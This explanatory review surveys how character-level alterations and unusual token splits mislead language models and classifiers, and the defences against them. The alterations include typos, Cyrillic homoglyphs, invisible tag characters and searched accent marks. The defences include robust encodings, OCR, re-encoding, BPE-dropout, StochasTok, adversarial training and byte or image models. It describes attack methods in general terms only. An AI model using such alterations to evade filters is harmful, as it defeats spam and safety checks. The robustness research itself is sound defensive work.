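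| With a recogniser that consults a second, larger one about unknown words | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| With a recogniser that replaces unknown words with "a" | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

People could still understand the altered reviews. In a check of 50 reviews that had misled the classifier, 48 kept their original sentiment, compared with 49 of 50 unaltered ones.

The recogniser in the third row made errors in 6.9% of words, compared with 10.6% for the one in the fourth, but it protected the classifier slightly less well. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to sensitivity, their term for the number of different outputs an attacker can produce by varying a typo. If every unrecognisable word becomes "a", the attacker has few options. But correctly spelled names can also become "a", which lowered accuracy on unaltered text from 89% to 84% in a test of whether two sentences mean the same.

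A year later, *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) showed the limits of this defence with a harder test, which allowed one typo in every word but again left the first and last letters intact. Even "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 possible versions under this rule. The table gives averages over six classification tasks.

| System | Accuracy on original text | Accuracy under attack |
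|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 86.2% | 6.6% or less |
| BERT with the recogniser that uses "a" | 78.2% | 35.3% or less |
| BERT with robust encodings | 76.1% | 71.3% |

Robust encodings group words that typos could confuse and replace every word in a group with the group's most frequent member, rather than trying to recover the right word. For example, a typo can turn both "at" and "aunt" into "aut". If the two words are in the same group, it doesn't matter which one "aut" stood for, but the classifier also can't tell "at" from "aunt" in clean text. Putting every word in its own group would keep the words distinct but remove the protection against typos. Jones and colleagues grouped the 100,000 most frequent words in a way that balances the two problems.

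This design makes it possible to calculate the worst case exactly. Let α(x) be the encoded form of a sentence x, g the classifier, y the correct label and B(x) the set of all permitted misspellings of x. The system is robust on x if

g(α(x′)) = y for every x′ in B(x).

Testing every misspelling would take too long, but most of them have the same encoding. In 66% of the film reviews, all permitted misspellings had the same encoding, so one check was enough. The 71.3% figure is therefore a guaranteed minimum against this family of typos. The other two figures are upper limits, because the search tried only a small share of the possible misspellings and may have missed errors.

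The guarantee lowers accuracy on clean text by 10 points. If a share q of all texts came from such an attacker, BERT alone would be right in at most 86.2 − 79.6q percent of cases and the protected system in at least 76.1 − 4.8q percent. These bounds are equal at q ≈ 0.135, so robust encodings improve overall accuracy if more than about one text in seven comes from a determined attacker, which might be true of spam but not of ordinary questions to a chatbot. Both defences also date from the time of BERT. Current large models lose far less accuracy from random typos, so they have less to gain from a method that discards information.

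### Reading a picture of the text

Optical character recognition (OCR) software reads text from images, so it does not use the stored code points. A program draws the text as it would appear on a screen, and the OCR software turns the picture back into characters. In the payment example, the picture shows 1234, so the model receives 1234 regardless of the order in which the digits were stored. "Bаnk" with a Cyrillic letter becomes plain "Bank" if the software reads the word correctly. Typos normally remain because they are visible in the picture.

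In the test by Boucher and colleagues described earlier, OCR stopped everything except some homoglyphs, but slightly reduced quality on clean text. The software misread homoglyphs more often than normal letters, so the protection weakened as their number grew. OCR works with an existing model without retraining. Microsoft says its email protection can also take a picture of a message and analyse the text it shows. However, OCR takes more computation than a fixed rule, and attackers can mislead the OCR software.

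Boucher and colleagues expected a well-designed table of look-alikes to work about as well as good OCR, but they called compiling one daunting because Unicode is so large. The RAID results support their expectation for a limited set of characters. A practical system could use a table for common look-alikes and send a text to OCR only if unusual characters remain.

### Re-encoding tokens

Changed splits are simpler to remedy, because a service can accept only strings and run the tokeniser itself. Anyone who has tokens must then decode them to text first. In the two examples below, "funding" is one token in the vocabulary and the tokeniser applies no normalisation.

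| Tokens before | Decoded string | Tokens after re-encoding |
|---|---|---|
| fund, ing | funding | funding |
| fund, [tag], ing | fund[tag]ing | fund, [tag], ing |

In the notation used earlier, every token sequence t that spells the string x satisfies κ(t) = x, so decoding t and re-encoding the result gives τ(κ(t)) = τ(x), the canonical tokenisation. This removes every non-canonical split but leaves altered characters unchanged, because decoding reproduces them.

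Re-encoding can also change the tokens in a model's own output. Gemma, for example, assigns a slightly higher probability to a non-canonical split of " tongueless" than to the canonical one. If a chat service stores a reply containing that split as text and re-encodes it for the next turn, the model receives different tokens from those it generated. Re-encoding does not repair a prompt that ends in a space, such as the unfinished proverb that caused problems for GPT-2, because the canonical tokenisation of that string already has the space as a separate token.

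### Keeping the original and using rare characters as a warning

A filter can avoid most of the damage that cleaning does to text by working on a copy. It checks the cleaned copy for "funding" or "paypal" and delivers the original, with its Persian spelling, flags and superscripts intact. This is enough for a spam filter, which only has to classify the message. A chatbot or translator has to work from either the cleaned text or the original. If its tokeniser applies NFKC, the model can't copy bold letters back in the same style, but if it receives the raw text, the altered characters can still mislead it.

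Cleaning can create a risk if a safety filter reads the cleaned text while the model reads the original, because the two are then processing different texts. Among other measures, *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends comparing the raw and cleaned versions, logging every character that cleaning removes or replaces, and raising an alert if any of these are control or format characters.

The difference between the original and cleaned text can be useful evidence of tampering, which the cleaned text alone no longer shows. During the phishing campaign, about 96% of the messages flagged by Microsoft's search rule for tag characters came from the campaign's finance-themed senders. Before the campaign, most of the messages it flagged were harmless, and many came from security products and researchers. A rare character is therefore a good reason to examine a message, but how often it indicates an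 attack depends on how many attacks are under way.

Other characters are weaker signs because they have normal uses, such as zero-width non-joiners in Persian and Cyrillic letters in Russian. A word that mixes Latin and Cyrillic letters, like "bаnk", is more suspicious, but "ѕсоре" passes that test because all its letters are Cyrillic. A program could also flag any word that has a look-alike in another script, but the Unicode Consortium warns that this would probably flag many legitimate Latin and Cyrillic words because so many letters in the two scripts look alike.

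## Tests of training models on varied splits and altered text

Cleaning changes the text before a model receives it, whereas training can teach the model that different token sequences mean the same thing. In training on varied splits, the model receives unaltered words tokenised in several ways, such as "funding" as one token or as "fund" and "ing". In training on altered text, it receives misspelt or disguised words, such as "funding" with a tag character inside, along with the correct answer for the original text. A model can handle new splits well even if its training text contained no tag characters or English words with a Cyrillic "а".

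### BPE-dropout

Kudo proposed training on varied splits in 2018. Each time a sentence came up in training, the program drew one of its possible splits at random. The method needed Kudo's own Unigram tokeniser, but most language models use BPE. Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita (2019), in *BPE-Dropout*, found a way to draw random splits from an ordinary list of BPE merges:

1. Write the word as single characters.
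2. List every merge that the current tokens allow.
3. Cross off each of these merges with probability p.
4. Apply the highest-priority merge that is left and go back to step 2. If none is left, stop.

A merge that the program drops in one round can return in the next. Here is one possible run on "lowest", using the earlier toy vocabulary, whose merges in order of priority are "es", "est", "lo" and "low".

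| Round | Tokens | Possible merges | Crossed off | Applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | l, o, w, e, s, t | e + s, l + o | e + s | l + o |
| 2 | lo, w, e, s, t | e + s, lo + w | none | e + s |
| 3 | lo, w, es, t | es + t, lo + w | lo + w | es + t |
| 4 | lo, w, est | lo + w | lo + w | none, so the program stops |

The result is "lo", "w" and "est" instead of the normal "low" and "est". Setting p to 0 gives normal BPE, and 1 gives single characters. Provilkov and colleagues used 0.1 for most languages, which made training sentences about 25% longer. At that setting, "lowest" would keep its normal split about 81% of the time. With high values of p, their models could not translate, because the training splits were too unlike the normal ones they received afterwards. *MaxMatch-Dropout* (2022) applies the same idea to WordPiece, BERT's tokeniser, by ignoring random vocabulary entries.

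### StochasTok

Sims, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *StochasTok*, start from the finished tokens and break them up:

1. Tokenise the text normally.
2. Pick a token at random.
3. If two vocabulary entries together spell the token, replace it with such a pair. If several pairs are possible, choose one at random.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, by default a tenth of the number of tokens.

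In the toy vocabulary, "low" can only split into "lo" and "w", because "ow" is not a token, and "est" can only split into "es" and "t". One step therefore turns "lowest" into "lo / w / est" or "low / es / t" with equal probability. BPE-dropout at p = 0.1 would produce "lo / w / est" 40 times as often as "low / es / t", because the merges that build "est" have priority and are usually complete before the program stops.

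StochasTok needs only the vocabulary, so it works with any tokeniser and with models that are already trained. Sims and colleagues trained small models of 50 million parameters on web text with normal splits, BPE-dropout or StochasTok. They then briefly trained all the models on the same letter puzzles, such as finding the word with the most n's, using normal splits. Only the StochasTok model became nearly perfect at the puzzles. StochasTok also worked when it was applied for 2,000 further steps to a model already trained for 30,000 steps with normal splits.

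Sims and colleagues also gave the models the same sentence opening, "The chef sighed and put the", split in six ways. The StochasTok model continued five of them with "dish on the table". The normally trained model's continuations ranged from "dish on the table" to "knife in his mouth". In a test of adding numbers up to 1,000, a model trained with StochasTok was nearly perfect with four ways of splitting the digits, three of which were absent from its training. A model trained on single digits failed almost completely with the other three ways of splitting them.

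### Biased and uniform sampling

Steger and colleagues point out that StochasTok favours some splits and can never produce others. Suppose it has divided a word into two tokens, and the first can be divided further in one way but the second in four. The next step picks either token with equal probability, so the first token's only split has a probability of 1/2 and each of the second token's splits has 1/8. A uniform choice among the five splits would give each a probability of 1/5.

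StochasTok misses the splits that it cannot reach through a series of two-way cuts. In the paper's example, "re", "vol" and "ution" are all in the vocabulary, but "revol" and "volution" are not, so StochasTok cannot make the first cut needed to split "revolution" into those three pieces.

Steger and colleagues designed two alternatives:

- StochasTok-Uni first decides how many cuts each token gets, in the same proportions as StochasTok. It then chooses among all the splits of the token with that many cuts, giving each the same probability.
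- Uniform-K fixes the number of cuts for the whole text and gives every split with that number the same probability. Its pieces can also cross the boundaries between normal tokens.

Listing every split is feasible for one token but not for a whole text, so Uniform-K uses a compact diagram of the possible splits, much like the graph used to count tokenisations.

### Robustness to new splits

Steger and colleagues varied the splits in pre-training (when a model learns from a large body of text), in fine-tuning (when it learns a particular task) and in the prompt. They tested the first two together on a 50-million-parameter model. The table shows its accuracy on a multiple-choice version of CUTE, the benchmark of letter tasks on which Llama did worse with single characters. The last column gives its accuracy when a program searched for splits that favoured a wrong answer.

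| Splits in pre-training | Splits in fine-tuning | Normal splits | Misleading splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| normal | normal | 62% | 7% |
| varied | normal | 79% | 21% |
| normal | varied | 74% | 43% |
| varied | varied | 86% | 71% |

Varied pre-training alone made the model better at the task but left it easy to mislead. Fine-tuning improved robustness more, and the two together worked best.

Varied pre-training also made the model worse on normally split web text, raising its perplexity from 30 to 53. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The model also lost about 2 to 5 points on four standard tests with normal splits, though it gained 3 to 11 with varied ones. Part of the loss may come from the scoring, which counts only the normal split of each answer, while the model has learned to give other splits some probability.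 Sims and colleagues found no such loss, but they added a fifth as many cuts.

Fine-tuning can avoid this problem by varying the splits only in the questions. Provilkov and colleagues similarly found that, in translation with 16 million sentence pairs, varying the splits in both languages gave worse results than normal BPE, while varying them only in the source language gave better results.

Steger and colleagues also tried varied splits on the one-billion-parameter Llama model from the earlier letter-puzzle test. They fine-tuned it on 10,000 questions, each with ten random splits.

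| Fine-tuning | Cuts added per token | Accuracy with normal splits | Change with random splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal splits | 0 | 94.0% | −29.8 points |
| StochasTok | 0.1 | 94.8% | −11.7 |
| StochasTok | 0.5 | 94.8% | −0.5 |
| Uniform-K | 0.1 | 93.8% | −4.8 |
| Uniform-K | 0.5 | 96.2% | −0.6 |
| Uniform-K | 1 | 94.8% | +2.8 |

With one cut for every two tokens, the loss almost disappeared and accuracy with normal splits did not fall. But letter puzzles are a favourable test, because small pieces expose the letters that the model has to find. This probably explains why the last model did better with random splits than with normal ones. Instruction-tuned models already handle random splits well on ordinary questions, so they have less to gain.

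### Varied examples in the prompt

A model can also learn from solved examples in its prompt, without further training. Steger and colleagues gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model ten examples followed by a question cut into many extra tokens. The extra cuts lowered accuracy on the letter puzzles from 83.8% to 72.3% when the examples had normal splits, but only from 86.4% to 80.7% when they had varied splits. On six tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the average loss was 3.6 points with normal splits in the examples and 2.1 with varied ones.

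*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* reports that increasing the number of examples did not make models more robust to typos. This is compatible with the result from Steger and colleagues, who changed how the examples were split, not how many there were.

### Misleading splits

Fine-tuning with Uniform-K raised the one-billion-parameter model's score from 6.1% to 69.6% on the most misleading splits that a search program found. Both figures are upper limits, because the program may have missed worse splits. It made a few changes to the split at a time, kept the most damaging ones and stopped when it found nothing more damaging.

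Varied examples in the prompt helped here too. The search lowered the larger model's accuracy from 83.8% to 18.8% with five normally split examples, and from 89.2% to 50.4% with five examples split by StochasTok. The varied examples reduced the loss from 65 points to 39 without changing the model, though Steger and colleagues call this robustness mild.

They also tested whether Uniform-K and StochasTok-Uni work better because they treat splits equally or because they cover more of them. One version of StochasTok could cut a token into three pieces as well as two, which widened its coverage but left it biased. A version of StochasTok-Uni treated splits equally but used only those that StochasTok can reach. Wider coverage made models harder to mislead when the search was more thorough or began from a random split, but equal treatment alone made no significant difference.

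### The theoretical argument

Steger and colleagues also derived a limit on how far a change in the tokens can move a model's output. For a model with one layer, the limit is

γ = √2 · ‖W‖ · (d/(d − 1))² · C₁C₂ · √k.

Here k is the number of changed tokens, W is the table of token vectors, ‖W‖ is the most that W can magnify a change, and d is the length of each vector. The constants C₁ and C₂ depend on the weights in the rest of the model. The derivation has three steps:

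1. Represent each token as a column with a 1 at its place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. Replacing one token changes its column by a distance of √2, so replacing k tokens changes the whole input by at most √(2k).
2. Looking up the vectors magnifies this change by at most ‖W‖.
3. The rest of the model magnifies it by at most (d/(d − 1))² · C₁C₂.

The limit only doubles when the number of changed tokens quadruples. The formula does not include the splits used in training, so varied splits can lower the limit only by making the weights smaller, and a lower limit does not guarantee smaller errors in practice. The first step also assumes that a new split replaces tokens in place, whereas a real split makes the sequence longer and shifts every later token.

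A measurement of the model's internal vectors supports their explanation more directly. Fine-tuning on varied splits brought the vectors for different splits of the same common English word closer together, especially in the later layers, while normal fine-tuning did not.

### Whether varied splits help with altered characters

Sims and colleagues left spelling mistakes to future work, but Provilkov and colleagues tested them. They trained translation models on varied splits of clean text, then removed, added or replaced one random character in about 10% of the words to be translated. The relative drops below are calculated from their BLEU scores, which measure how closely a translation matches a human one.

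| Translation | Drop after normal training | Drop after BPE-dropout |
|---|---|---|
| English to German | 10.8% | 7.1% |
| German to English | 9.1% | 6.3% |
| English to French, 4 million sentence pairs | 9.2% | 5.1% |
| English to French, 16 million sentence pairs | 9.1% | 5.4% |

BPE-dropout removed about 30% to 45% of the loss caused by misspellings, although the models had not trained on misspelt text. This is probably because typos break words into small tokens, which normal training seldom uses for common words. After BPE-dropout, tokens with similar vectors also had more letters in common, so the fragments of a misspelt word may have vectors closer to that of the word itself.

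Only Steger and colleagues tested both new splits and altered characters. They gave their smallest model the TokSuite questions.

| Splits in pre-training | TokSuite accuracy, normal splits | TokSuite accuracy, extra cuts |
|---|---|---|
| normal | 37.5% | 29.7% |
| varied | 36.2% | 35.4% |

Pre-training on varied splits clearly helped when the questions also had unusual splits. It did not help overall when the splits were normal and only the text was altered. Accuracy rose from 29% to 41% on questions with typos from hitting neighbouring keys, but fell from 59% to 41% on contractions. Each of these results rests on few questions, and guessing would score about 25%, so the model may have been too weak to show a benefit.

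Neither study gives separate results for homoglyphs or invisible characters, but varied splits probably help less with these. Splitting clean English text can produce "b" and "nk", but never the bytes of a Cyrillic "а" or a tag character. This training can teach the model what the pieces around the foreign character mean, but not to read "а" as "a" or ignore the tag.

### Training on altered characters

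A model can learn this from altered text. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes adversarial training as training on examples that a program creates to attack the model in its current state. If B(x) is the set of permitted alterations of a text x, y is the correct answer and L is the model's error, each step tries to reduce

the largest value of L(x′, y) for any x′ in B(x).

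Finding the worst alteration at every training step takes a lot of computation. Adding altered copies of the training texts in advance, as in the VIPER and spam experiments, takes less. According to the review, adversarial training strengthens a model against the types of attack used in training.

It is less certain how well training on one type of alteration protects a model against others. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* and the VIPER experiments, training on other alterations protected somewhat against look-alikes, but less than training on look-alikes did. A model therefore still seems to need examples of particular substitutes.

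In the spam study, the BERT filter also wrongly flagged more legitimate messages after training on every kind of alteration. The rate rose from 0.30% to 0.82%, or from 15 to 41 of the 5,000 legitimate messages in the test set.

The evidence on larger models comes mainly from programming. In *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models of one to seven billion parameters on about 30,000 programming requests altered with typos, swapped letters, changes of case, synonyms and rewording. Compared with fine-tuning on the original requests, this usually reduced the relative drop by around 4% to 6%. It also usually lowered the share of unaltered problems solved at the first attempt by around 1% to 3%. The least robust models benefited most.

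These ranges combine changes to characters with changes to wording, so the benefit for typos alone may be larger or smaller. When Liu and colleagues trained a model on a single kind of alteration, they tested it only on related kinds. For example, they tested a model trained on typos on swapped letters and changes of case as well, but not on homoglyphs or invisible characters. Leading chatbots are much larger than the models in these tests, and their training data presumably includes many common typos from web text, so training on rare characters might help them more than training on further typos.

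Neither the spam study nor the programming study tested new splits of unaltered text. Training on typos exposes a model to small fragments, which might help it with such splits. But the fragments always come with a changed spelling, so a model that learns to read "fundnig" may still fail to read "fund" and "ing" as "funding".

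## Tests of models that read bytes or images

Researchers can remove a model's subword vocabulary instead of training the model to cope with its tokeniser. The model then reads either the bytes of a text or an image of it. Bytes should help most with typos, which leave most of a word's bytes unchanged. Homoglyphs and invisible characters barely change how a word looks, so images should help most with those.

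### One word in bytes

The word "scope" takes five bytes, one for each letter.

| Version | Bytes | Change |
|---|---|---|
| scope | 73 63 6F 70 65 | none |
| scooe (wrong key) | 73 63 6F 6F 65 | one byte differs |
| scoep (swapped letters) | 73 63 6F 65 70 | two bytes trade places |
| scope with a zero-width space after "sco" | 73 63 6F E2 80 8B 70 65 | three extra bytes |
| sсope with a Cyrillic "с" | 73 D1 81 6F 70 65 | two bytes replace one |
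| ѕсоре, entirely Cyrillic | D1 95 D1 81 D0 BE D1 80 D0 B5 | no byte in common |

When Tao and colleagues altered 10% of the characters in a text, the number of token changes equalled 66% to 86% of the original token count, depending on the subword tokeniser. The same alterations would change only about 10% of a byte model's sequence, if the old and new characters took one byte each.

The all-Cyrillic version gives a byte model ten different bytes, and the model can learn only from its training text that D1 81 sometimes replaces "c". The small byte model in the LEGIT study seems to have learned some links like this.

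### ByT5

In *ByT5*, Xue, Barua and colleagues (2021) adapted Google's multilingual model mT5 to read bytes. Both models have an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. ByT5 needs only 256 input vectors, one for each possible byte, plus a few for special purposes. In the 1.23-billion-parameter version of mT5, the vocabulary takes up 42% of the parameters. ByT5 uses that capacity for its layers instead. Its encoder is three times as deep as its decoder, perhaps because the encoder has to make up for the missing table of word pieces.

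Xue and colleagues tested how well the two models, at equal size, judge whether one sentence follows from another. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost when the researchers altered the text. In the last two columns, the models had also trained on text altered in the same way.

| Alteration | mT5, no practice | ByT5, no practice | mT5, with practice | ByT5, with practice |
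|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of characters missing | 18.3 | 11.4 | 10.2 | 8.2 |
| A fifth of characters repeated | 12.3 | 5.9 | 8.5 | 4.1 |
| Spaced capitals ("A N O W L") | 34.4 | 24.4 | 32.0 | 8.7 |
| All capitals | 8.1 | 1.7 | 7.0 | 1.5 |
| Random capitals | 19.2 | 5.9 | 25.7 | 1.5 |

ByT5 lost less accuracy than mT5 in every case, and their starting accuracies (79.7% for ByT5, 81.1% for mT5) are too close to explain the difference. ByT5's proportional advantage was largest for changes of case. A byte model has to learn only that 26 pairs of bytes are equivalent to handle English capitals, whereas random capitals can make a tokeniser split each word into a different set of tokens. Missing characters are closer to ordinary typos, and on these ByT5 avoided 38% of mT5's loss without training on such text and 20% with it. None of the five alterations involved homoglyphs or invisible characters.

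ByT5 had trained on about a quarter as much text as mT5, which should have put it at a disadvantage in this comparison. But one mT5 token covers 4.1 bytes on average, so ByT5 also does more computation on each sentence, which may explain some of its robustness. The extra computation meant that ByT5 took 33% longer to train. In use, it was 6.4 to 9.5 times slower than mT5 at judging sentence pairs and 3.7 to 6.4 times slower at summarising documents, though about as fast at converting single words to sounds.

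ByT5's advantage on English noise almost disappeared in TokSuite, where Altıntaş and colleagues gave every model the same design. That design may not have suited a model that reads bytes. Xue and colleagues found that ByT5's accuracy on the sentence pairs was 2.9 points lower when its encoder and decoder were equally deep than when its encoder was deeper than its decoder. The same change altered mT5's accuracy by only 0.4 points.

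### Models that group bytes

A model can save computation by grouping bytes into patches and running its largest part once per patch. *Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2024) describes such a model, built at Meta. A small encoder turns the bytes of each patch into one vector, a large model processes these vectors, and a small decoder turns the results back into bytes.

A separate model with 100 million parameters decides where patches begin. It estimates the probability p(v) of each possible next byte v and calculates how uncertain the prediction is:

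H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v), summed over all 256 byte values.

H is 0 if the next byte is certain and 2 if four bytes are equally likely. A new patch starts where H is high or, in the largest model, where it rises sharply. In "George R.R. Martin", for example, the "G" is hard to predict and forms its own patch. The "e" starts another patch, which runs to the end of the name because the rest is easy to guess. A typo probably makes the following letters harder to predict, so the model would tend to use more steps on a damaged word.

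Pagnoni and colleagues compared models with 8 billion parameters on a test of choosing the right continuation of a passage. They used the same five kinds of alteration as the ByT5 study.

| Model | Training text | Original passages | Altered passages | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 design | 1 trillion tokens | 79.1% | 56.9% | 28% |
| Byte Latent Transformer | the same text | 80.6% | 65.1% | 19% |
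| Llama 3.1 | 16 trillion tokens | 80.7% | 64.3% | 20% |

The paper gives the byte model's average on altered passages as 64.3%, but the five scores behind it average 65.1%. Reading bytes clearly helped when models were trained on equal amounts of text. But Llama 3.1 nearly matched the byte model because it had more training. On passages with missing characters, it scored 57.3%, compared with 58.2% for the byte model.

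The patches avoid much of the extra computation that reading bytes requires. The tested model's patches averaged 4.5 bytes, about the length of a Llama 3 token. Patches of eight bytes would reduce the computation needed to run the model by up to 50%, with slightly lower scores on some tests.

H-Net, a 2025 design, learns the boundaries between groups of bytes together with the rest of the model instead of using a separate predictor. It compares each byte's vector with the previous byte's and starts a new group where the two differ enough.

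### Converting an existing model

Training a competitive language model from the beginning is very expensive, so Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Bolmo*, converted one that already existed. They started with Olmo 3, an open subword model with 7 billion parameters, in two stages:

1. They froze the main layers and trained a new byte encoder, byte decoder and boundary predictor to reproduce the behaviour of the original model. This took 9.8 billion tokens of text.
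2. They trained the whole model on 39.3 billion tokens, less than 1% of what a model of this kind normally needs.

The boundary predictor looks one byte ahead. A sensible place to cut "flowerbed" is after "flower", but a program has to read the "b" before it can make that cut, since the word could have been "flowers".

Bolmo came close to Olmo 3 on most tests and did better on code and letter tasks, but its mathematics score fell from 55.3% to 48.9%. Minixhofer and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to further training in general rather than to reading bytes.

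On CUTE, the English benchmark of letter tasks, the byte-level model Bolmo scored 78.6% and Olmo 3, the subword model it was converted from, scored 56.9%. Most of that gain came from training on similar exercises, which were included in the text used for the conversion. *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) reports 72.9% for the equivalent subword model, so reading bytes accounts for about 6 points of the gain.

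Bolmo may also have inherited some of the old tokeniser's trouble with typos. In the first stage, its boundary predictor learned to place over 99% of the old boundaries correctly. Bolmo also adds to each byte's vector the old vector of the longest subword token that ends there. A typo could therefore still break a word into odd pieces inside Bolmo, although the model can also use the individual bytes. The main comparison with Olmo 3 included no misspelt questions, so it does not show how much this matters.

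### What grouping costs

Edman and Fraser tested whether grouping bytes into words makes a model worse at working with letters. They trained English models with about 400 million parameters that differed in how many layers processed bytes and how many processed whole words. They then trained the models further on data that included letter tasks. Speeds are relative to the model that uses bytes throughout.

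| Design | CUTE score | Speed in training | Speed in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes in every layer | 76.6% | 1 | 1 |
| Byte layers spread among word layers, three quarters words | 68.1% | 2.04 | 1.87 |
| Word layers in one block, three quarters words | 54.9% | 2.04 | 1.87 |
| Subwords | 39.7% | 3.21 | 3.62 |

The design with one block of word layers most resembles Bolmo and the Byte Latent Transformer. Spreading the byte layers out raised the score by 13 points at the same speed. In smaller models, Edman and Fraser also changed one part of the layers at a time. A model with ten word layers out of twelve scored 0.1%. It scored 44.0% when attention in those ten layers worked on bytes, and 2.6% when the feedforward networks did instead. To work with letters, a model apparently needs to compare them directly, which attention does.

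Rearranging letters, which CUTE tests, is a different skill from reading damaged words, so a high CUTE score is poor evidence that a model can read typos. The Byte Latent Transformer scored 54.1% on CUTE and Llama 3.1 only 20.0%, but they did almost equally well on altered passages.

A compromise that needs less compute keeps the tokeniser but builds each token's vector from its bytes, so that tokens with similar spellings start out with similar vectors. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) describes a test of this with 110 pairs of prompts, with and without typos, on models of 124 million parameters. The model with vectors built from bytes did better on every overall measure, although typos added the same number of tokens for both models. The result comes from a single training run, and both models still failed where they had not learned the answer.

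### Reading pictures of text

Some models take in images of whole stretches of text as they appear on a screen, which extends the idea behind VIPER's picture vectors. Salesky and colleagues built a translation model of this kind in 2021. PIXEL, a more general language model that reads text as patches of an image, followed in 2022.

Let r(x) be the picture of a text x and f the model that reads it. If two strings produce the same picture, the model has to treat them in the same way:

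if r(x) = r(x′), then f(r(x)) = f(r(x′)).

An invisible character has no effect on a model that reads text only as an image, provided the font draws nothing for it. A homoglyph also has no effect if the font gives it exactly the same shape as the letter it replaces. However, the model then cannot detect a Cyrillic letter in a web address if it looks identical to a Latin one. Typos, accents and imperfect look-alikes change the image, so they may still affect the model.

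*See the Text* (Xing, Yan and colleagues, 2025) introduced SeeTok, which adapts existing models that accept both text and images. SeeTok draws the text in small type on a long strip and cuts the strip into squares of 14 by 14 pixels. The model combines every four squares into one vector, which covers about 4.4 ordinary tokens of English.

Most of the tests used Qwen2.5-VL, a model with 3 billion parameters. It could already read text in images but was poor at following instructions in that form, so Xing and colleagues trained it further on questions presented as images. The table gives average scores over five tests: three on factual questions, one on academic knowledge and one on sentiment.

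| Input | Further training examples | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Text | none | 37.3% |
| Text | 145,000 | 37.8% |
| Pictures | none | 27.3% |
| Pictures | 145,000 | 34.1% |
| Pictures | 658,000 | 37.8% |

Xing and colleagues conclude that models do as well with pictures of text as with the text itself. But when both versions were trained on the same number of examples, text was almost 4 points ahead. Pictures need fewer vectors, so training on more of them may take no more computation. The conclusion also depends on the sentiment test, where the best picture version scored 44.4% and the original text version 28.8%. Without that test, the picture version averages 36.1% and the text version 39.4%.

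SeeTok's savings are clearer. On trivia questions, reading the text as pictures reduced computation by 70.5% and answer time by 33.5%. Time probably fell by less than computation because SeeTok still writes its answers with the ordinary subword vocabulary. The savings were larger in languages whose words the tokeniser splits into many small tokens. In Georgian, pictures needed one-thirteenth as many vectors as the text needed tokens.

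Xing and colleagues measured robustness by altering the questions in MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. They shuffled, added and removed characters, replaced 20%, 40% or 60% of letters with similar-looking ones such as "ĉ" for "c", and changed or deleted whole words. The picture version lost much less accuracy than the text version each time, and the difference grew as more of the text was altered.

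A smaller loss does not necessarily mean that the model handles altered questions better than the text version. It scored 52.5% on the original questions, compared with 61.9% for the text version, so it would answer more altered questions correctly only where its loss was more than 9.4 points smaller. Its score also started closer to the 25% expected from guessing, so it had less room to fall.

SeeTok's gains were modest on tasks that depend directly on letters. It counted letters correctly 65.0% of the time, compared with 58.0% for the text version. It restored 12.5% of completely scrambled words, compared with 10.9% for the text version.

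### Accents that mislead image readers

In *When Vision Fails*, Boucher, Blessing and colleagues (2023) tested whether visible marks could mislead models that read text as images. Four of the five researchers had proposed OCR in 2021 as a general defence against invisible characters and homoglyphs. For the 2023 paper, the team added up to five accents or similar marks to each text, using a program to search for the marks and positions that did the most damage. They made 500 altered texts for each number of marks.

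The researchers tested systems including a translator and a toxic comment classifier that received their text through OCR, a translator that worked directly from pictures, and a question-answering model based on CANINE, which reads characters rather than pictures. The systems' scores are on different scales, so only the relative drops are comparable.

| System | Original score | With up to five marks | Relative drop |
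|---|---|---|---|
| English to French, through OCR | 60.9 | 24.2 | 60% |
| Toxic comments, through OCR | 87.6 | 31.8 | 64% |
| German to English, from pictures | 57.9 | 24.5 | 58% |
| Question answering, from characters | 67.6 | 5.0 | 93% |

Two marks were enough to push the toxic comment classifier below 50%, the score for guessing.

To check that people could still read such texts, Boucher and colleagues surveyed 200 workers on Mechanical Turk and kept 194 after removing poor-quality answers. The workers retyped short sentences without the marks, and 93.3% to 97.9% got them right, depending on the sentence. Most mistakes were similar words, such as "tube" for "tub". The workers also judged whether each of twelve sentences was toxic. On average, 96% answered correctly, with a range of 80.4% to 99.5% across the sentences.

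Six of these twelve sentences had misled the classifier. At least 93.8% of the workers were right on each of those six, so they are clear cases of text that people can read and the system misjudges. The survey does not show how often this happens, because the researchers picked short sentences by hand. It also did not include versions without accents, so some of the workers' errors may have nothing to do with accents. The lowest figure was for "this band sucks anyways", which people may disagree about.

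These results are compatible with SeeTok's. Xing and colleagues also added accents, but at random, whereas Boucher and colleagues searched for the worst case.

The accent test dates from 2023, and models that read images have improved since. But in the 2026 Chinese benchmark described earlier, recent models still lost about a fifth of their correct labels when they received altered posts as pictures. That benchmark did not search for the most harmful changes, so it does not show how these models would respond to accents chosen that way. On this evidence, showing a model text as a picture solves the problem of changes that nobody can see, but only narrows the gap for changes that people see and ignore.

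Boucher and colleagues recommend deleting separate accent marks before drawing the text. This fully stops their attack, but it also removes marks that some languages need. For those languages, they suggest training the model on marked text instead.

### Why subword tokens remain in use

Minixhofer and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that all leading language models still relied on subword tokens. Firestone and colleagues' November 2025 survey of published model families also lists only subword tokenisers. It covers OpenAI's models since GPT-2, Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral, among others. Many of these tokenisers are called "byte-level" because their vocabularies start from single bytes, but they merge the bytes into longer pieces before passing them to the model.

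Both accounts are a year old, so they may not describe what the leading models of late 2026 use. But in September 2026 Edman and Fraser still named the Byte Latent Transformer and Bolmo, which have 7 to 8 billion parameters, among the best byte models.

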